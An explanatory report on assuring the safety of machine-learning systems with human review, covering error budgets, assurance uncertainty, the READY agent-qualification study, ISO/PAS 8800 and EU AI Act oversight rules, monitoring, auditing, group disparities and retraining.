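| Included in the argument | Highest t with correct labels | Highest t with 0.1% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.20% | 0.10% |
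| Use outside the intended conditions (0.05%) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Detection of at least 30% of misses during operation | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| A location check that notices most trips abroad | 0.25% | 0.15% |

With testing alone and perfect labels, the detector must miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 test images. If 0.1% of the labels may be wrong, it must miss fewer than 64, because each wrong label could hide a miss. Labelling more carefully can therefore matter as much as improving the detector.

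In the example, the check detected 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%, but with so few misses, only 30% can be included with high confidence.

Kläs and colleagues count the location check but not the more advanced methods of recognising unfamiliar inputs. They recommend these methods as a last line of defence, but see no sound way to measure how many unfamiliar inputs the methods would catch. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) similarly warns that engineers can test a detector on unfamiliar objects they have thought of, but can't check before the system is in use whether those resemble the ones it will encounter.

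The calculation treats a miss as harmless once the check has detected it, and does not cover how the rest of the vehicle responds. For a system that refers doubtful cases to people, this omits the reviewers' errors. In the running example, the threshold detects 348 of the 407 errors, so a calculation of this kind would leave 59. Reviewers make another 75, which brings the true total to 134. An organisation that adopts the formula for such a system has to add a term for the checker's errors.

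### Doubt about the argument itself

A correct calculation can still give the wrong answer about safety. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) call this problem assurance uncertainty, meaning a lack of knowledge about whether the safety argument is complete and valid. They borrow a scale from economics to distinguish four levels at which doubt can arise.

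The first level of uncertainty is chance variation in outcomes. The second is the statistical uncertainty of an estimate, which a confidence interval describes. The third is whether the evidence is complete and relevant, for instance whether the test photographs include snow. The fourth is whether anyone understands the situation well enough to know what evidence to collect. More test cases of the same kind narrow the confidence interval but don't reduce uncertainty at the third and fourth levels, where the researchers find the argument most vulnerable.

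A test can misestimate the failure rate if its mix of cases differs from the mix in use, because tests usually count every case equally. Suppose a model errs on 0.5% of cases in dry weather and 4% in rain. If 5% of the test cases involve rain, the measured error rate is about 0.7%. In a city where 20% of cases involve rain, the same model's true error rate is 1.2%. Dong and colleagues therefore include the expected mix of inputs in their estimate of reliability, together with evidence on whether small changes to an input change the answer.

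Another source is the choice of what to measure. A requirement such as "don't hit pedestrians" is hard to test directly, so engineers test properties they believe are related to it, such as the share of pedestrians that the model detects. But a model that detects 99% of pedestrians can still be unsafe if it misses those closest to the car. Burton and Herd conclude that numbers alone can't support the safety argument. It also needs reasons to believe the measurements are the right ones, and engineers have to keep revising it after the system is in use.

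The National Academies report recommends that the people who verify a system collect their data separately from the people who build it. If two teams independently list the situations a system must handle and their lists agree, that is some evidence that the lists are complete. The report also notes that calibrating a model's uncertainty takes comparatively few cases, as long as they closely resemble the ones it is used on.

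### Qualifying an agent together with its reviewers

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, apply these ideas to AI agents. Their method, READY, calculates the reliability of an agent and its reviewers with the same formula as the error budget above, using success rates instead of error rates. It has three steps:

1. Run the agent on representative cases and record its confidence and whether it succeeded.
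2. On half of the cases, find the threshold that reaches the target reliability with the fewest human reviews.
3. Fix that threshold and test it on the other half. The system qualifies only if the lower 95% bound on its reliability reaches the target.

The researchers tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The target was 76%, and the researchers assumed that human reviewers would be right on 90% of the cases they received.

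| Agent | Accuracy without review | Cases reviewed | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | no |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | only with full review |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were about equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more reviews because its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well. GLM-5.2 was more accurate than either. Its estimate exceeded the target, but its lower bound did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different confidence values, so there were few possible thresholds, and none that left any answers unreviewed met the requirement in the second step.

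That requirement included a safety margin. The researchers looked for thresholds that exceeded the target by at least five percentage points on the first half of the cases. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds chosen this way passed the final test, compared with 46% of those chosen without a margin.

The 90% figure for reviewer accuracy is the weakest part of the evidence, because no person reviewed any of the cases. The researchers partly make up for this by calculating how accurate reviewers would need to be. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right 68% of the time, whereas GPT-5.4 would need them to be right 81% of the time. An organisation can compare these figures with how often its own reviewers are right on referred cases with known answers.

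A system that meets a 76% target can still be wrong in almost a quarter of cases, so the study demonstrates the method rather than an acceptable level of safety. The 375 cases in the final test would also be far too few for a strict target, because even with no errors they could only show an error rate below about 0.8%. Scale AI, the company behind READY, sells evaluation services and has an interest in the approach, but any organisation can repeat the calculation on its own records.

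### What standards and the law require

The main document on AI safety in road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, a specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It builds on ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't capable enough, as when a working camera and network fail to recognise a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety requirements for the AI component, the quality and completeness of its data, design measures that limit the effect of its failures, testing, and the evidence for an assurance argument. A second component that checks doubtful results is one such design measure. The specification doesn't set a single confidence threshold for all vehicles, so each manufacturer has to justify its own.

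The EU AI Act applies to many more fields. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias. The article does not require a person to confirm every result, so a system that refers only doubtful cases to a person can comply if its overseers can also intervene in the others.

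Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, for example when software matches a face in a crowd against a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, whatever the software's confidence. Separate checks matter because a second person who simply follows the first adds no protection. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The rule doesn't apply to systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

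These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

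### Monitoring referrals and changed results

An assurance argument describes the system as it was during testing, so the organisation has to keep checking that the description still fits. The referral rate is the easiest figure to track because measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In the running example, the number of referrals would fall between about 1,430 and 1,570 on 95% of days if cases were independent and the underlying rate didn't change. Real cases often arrive in related groups, so the organisation should base its alarm threshold on the variation in its own records.

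A sudden rise in referrals usually means that the inputs have changed. A fall may mean that the model has become more confident without becoming more accurate.

The overturn rate is the share of referred results that reviewers change, about 26% in the running example. If it drops to 15%, the model may have improved, or the reviewers may have started to agree with it too readily. Mixing in cases with known answers, as described earlier, helps distinguish these explanations. The overturn rate does not measure errors in results above the threshold.

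### Auditing accepted results

To find those errors, the organisation has to check a random sample of accepted results. With 100 audits a day and an error rate of 0.69%, it would find about 21 errors in 30 days. The true rate would then probably lie between 0.4% and 1.1%. If the organisation set an alarm at 30 errors a month, there would be a false alarm about once every 30 months. If the error rate doubled, the alarm would go off in about 97% of months. For an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the same audit would find only about one error every three months, and checking 30,000 cases would take 300 days.

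Auditors' mistakes can distort the measured error rate far more than chance does. If auditors err on 5% of cases, they will wrongly reject about 149 of the 2,979 correct results in a month and correctly reject about 20 of the 21 wrong ones. Someone who counted all 169 disagreements as errors would conclude that 5.6% of accepted results were wrong, eight times the true rate. A more reliable source, such as an expert panel or a later outcome, therefore has to settle the disagreements. This is manageable because a panel would review only 169 cases instead of 3,000.

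### Results for different groups

An overall improvement can leave some people worse off. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this on five datasets of images and text in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021). They found that withholding the least confident results can widen the differences in accuracy between groups. Accuracy on accepted cases can fall for some groups while the average rises. This happens when a model relies on a misleading cue and is confidently wrong about the people for whom the cue fails.

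The running example could contain such a group with the same totals. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 daily cases come from customers whose documents look unusual.

| | Cases | Errors | Error rate | Accepted | Accepted errors | Accepted-case error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual documents | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% | 600 | 50 | 8.3% |
| All others | 9,000 | 327 | 3.6% | 7,900 | 9 | 0.1% |

The threshold reduces the error rate among accepted results from 3.6% to 0.1% for most customers, but raises it slightly for those with unusual documents. Their error rate goes from about twice that of other customers to more than 70 times. The overall rate of 0.69% does not show this difference. A random audit would show it, but only if the organisation recorded which group each case belonged to, because about 18 of the 21 errors found each month would come from the smaller group. The organisation could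 then refer more of that group's cases or collect more of its documents for training.

### Updating the argument in use

Monitoring results should change how much confidence people have in the original claims. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, links claims to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a limit. If a measurement crosses its limit, the claim no longer holds. Some indicators, such as the number of accidents, show harm that has already happened. Others, such as the number of low-confidence results, can give an early warning.

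*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) turns such indicators into a measure of confidence that is updated while the system is in use. The example is a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.7%. In use, software examines ten video frames at a time and counts a frame as a failure if the network misses at least half of the nearby cones.

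With r good frames and s failures, the evidence from each set of ten has three parts:

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.17. If three of the ten fail, belief is 0.58 and disbelief 0.25. The method thus shifts confidence from belief to disbelief as soon as failures occur, and lets belief recover slowly as good frames accumulate. If the software simply added these ten frames to the test results instead, the detection rate would only fall from 95.7% to 95.6%.

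This makes the measure useful for deciding when to slow down or call in more reviewers. But because it gives recent failures extra weight, it doesn't estimate how often the network fails and can't replace the bounds in the error budget. The researchers tested it only in a simulator, where the software had the position of every cone. On a real road, a missed cone leaves no record, so the operator would have to rely on indirect signs or later audits.

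### Retraining on the right cases

Reviewers produce a correct answer for most referred cases, but these cases alone are a biased sample for retraining the model. The model is wrong on 23% of referred cases but only 4% of all cases, so recalibrating it on referrals alone would make it far too cautious about easy cases.

The more serious problem is that the referred cases leave out the model's confident mistakes. Suppose the model gives a new kind of fraud a score of 0.97 as a genuine payment. No reviewer sees it, so retraining never corrects the mistake. If engineers also treat accepted results as correct answers, the new model learns to classify this fraud as genuine and may become even more confident about it.

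The random audit supplies the missing cases. The organisation checks 100 of the 8,500 results it accepts each day, so each audited case represents 85 accepted results, and engineers can give it 85 times the weight of a referred case. On average, the audit finds 0.69 errors a day. Multiplying this by 85 gives about 59, the number that actually occurred. The estimate is unstable over short periods because each audited error counts as 85, so engineers need to collect several months of audits before relying on it.

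Engineers also need a plan for new kinds of input. The National Academies report calls for them to continually identify unfamiliar cases, collect examples for both training and testing, and retrain the system to handle them.

Retraining also invalidates the earlier evidence, since the old model made the 59 errors in 8,500 cases. According to Chatrath and colleagues, the organisation can recalculate from its existing records if only the target or the cost of a review changes, but it has to run the agent again if the agent, its tools or the kind of case changes. If a threshold fails its final test, the organisation needs new cases to test an adjusted one.
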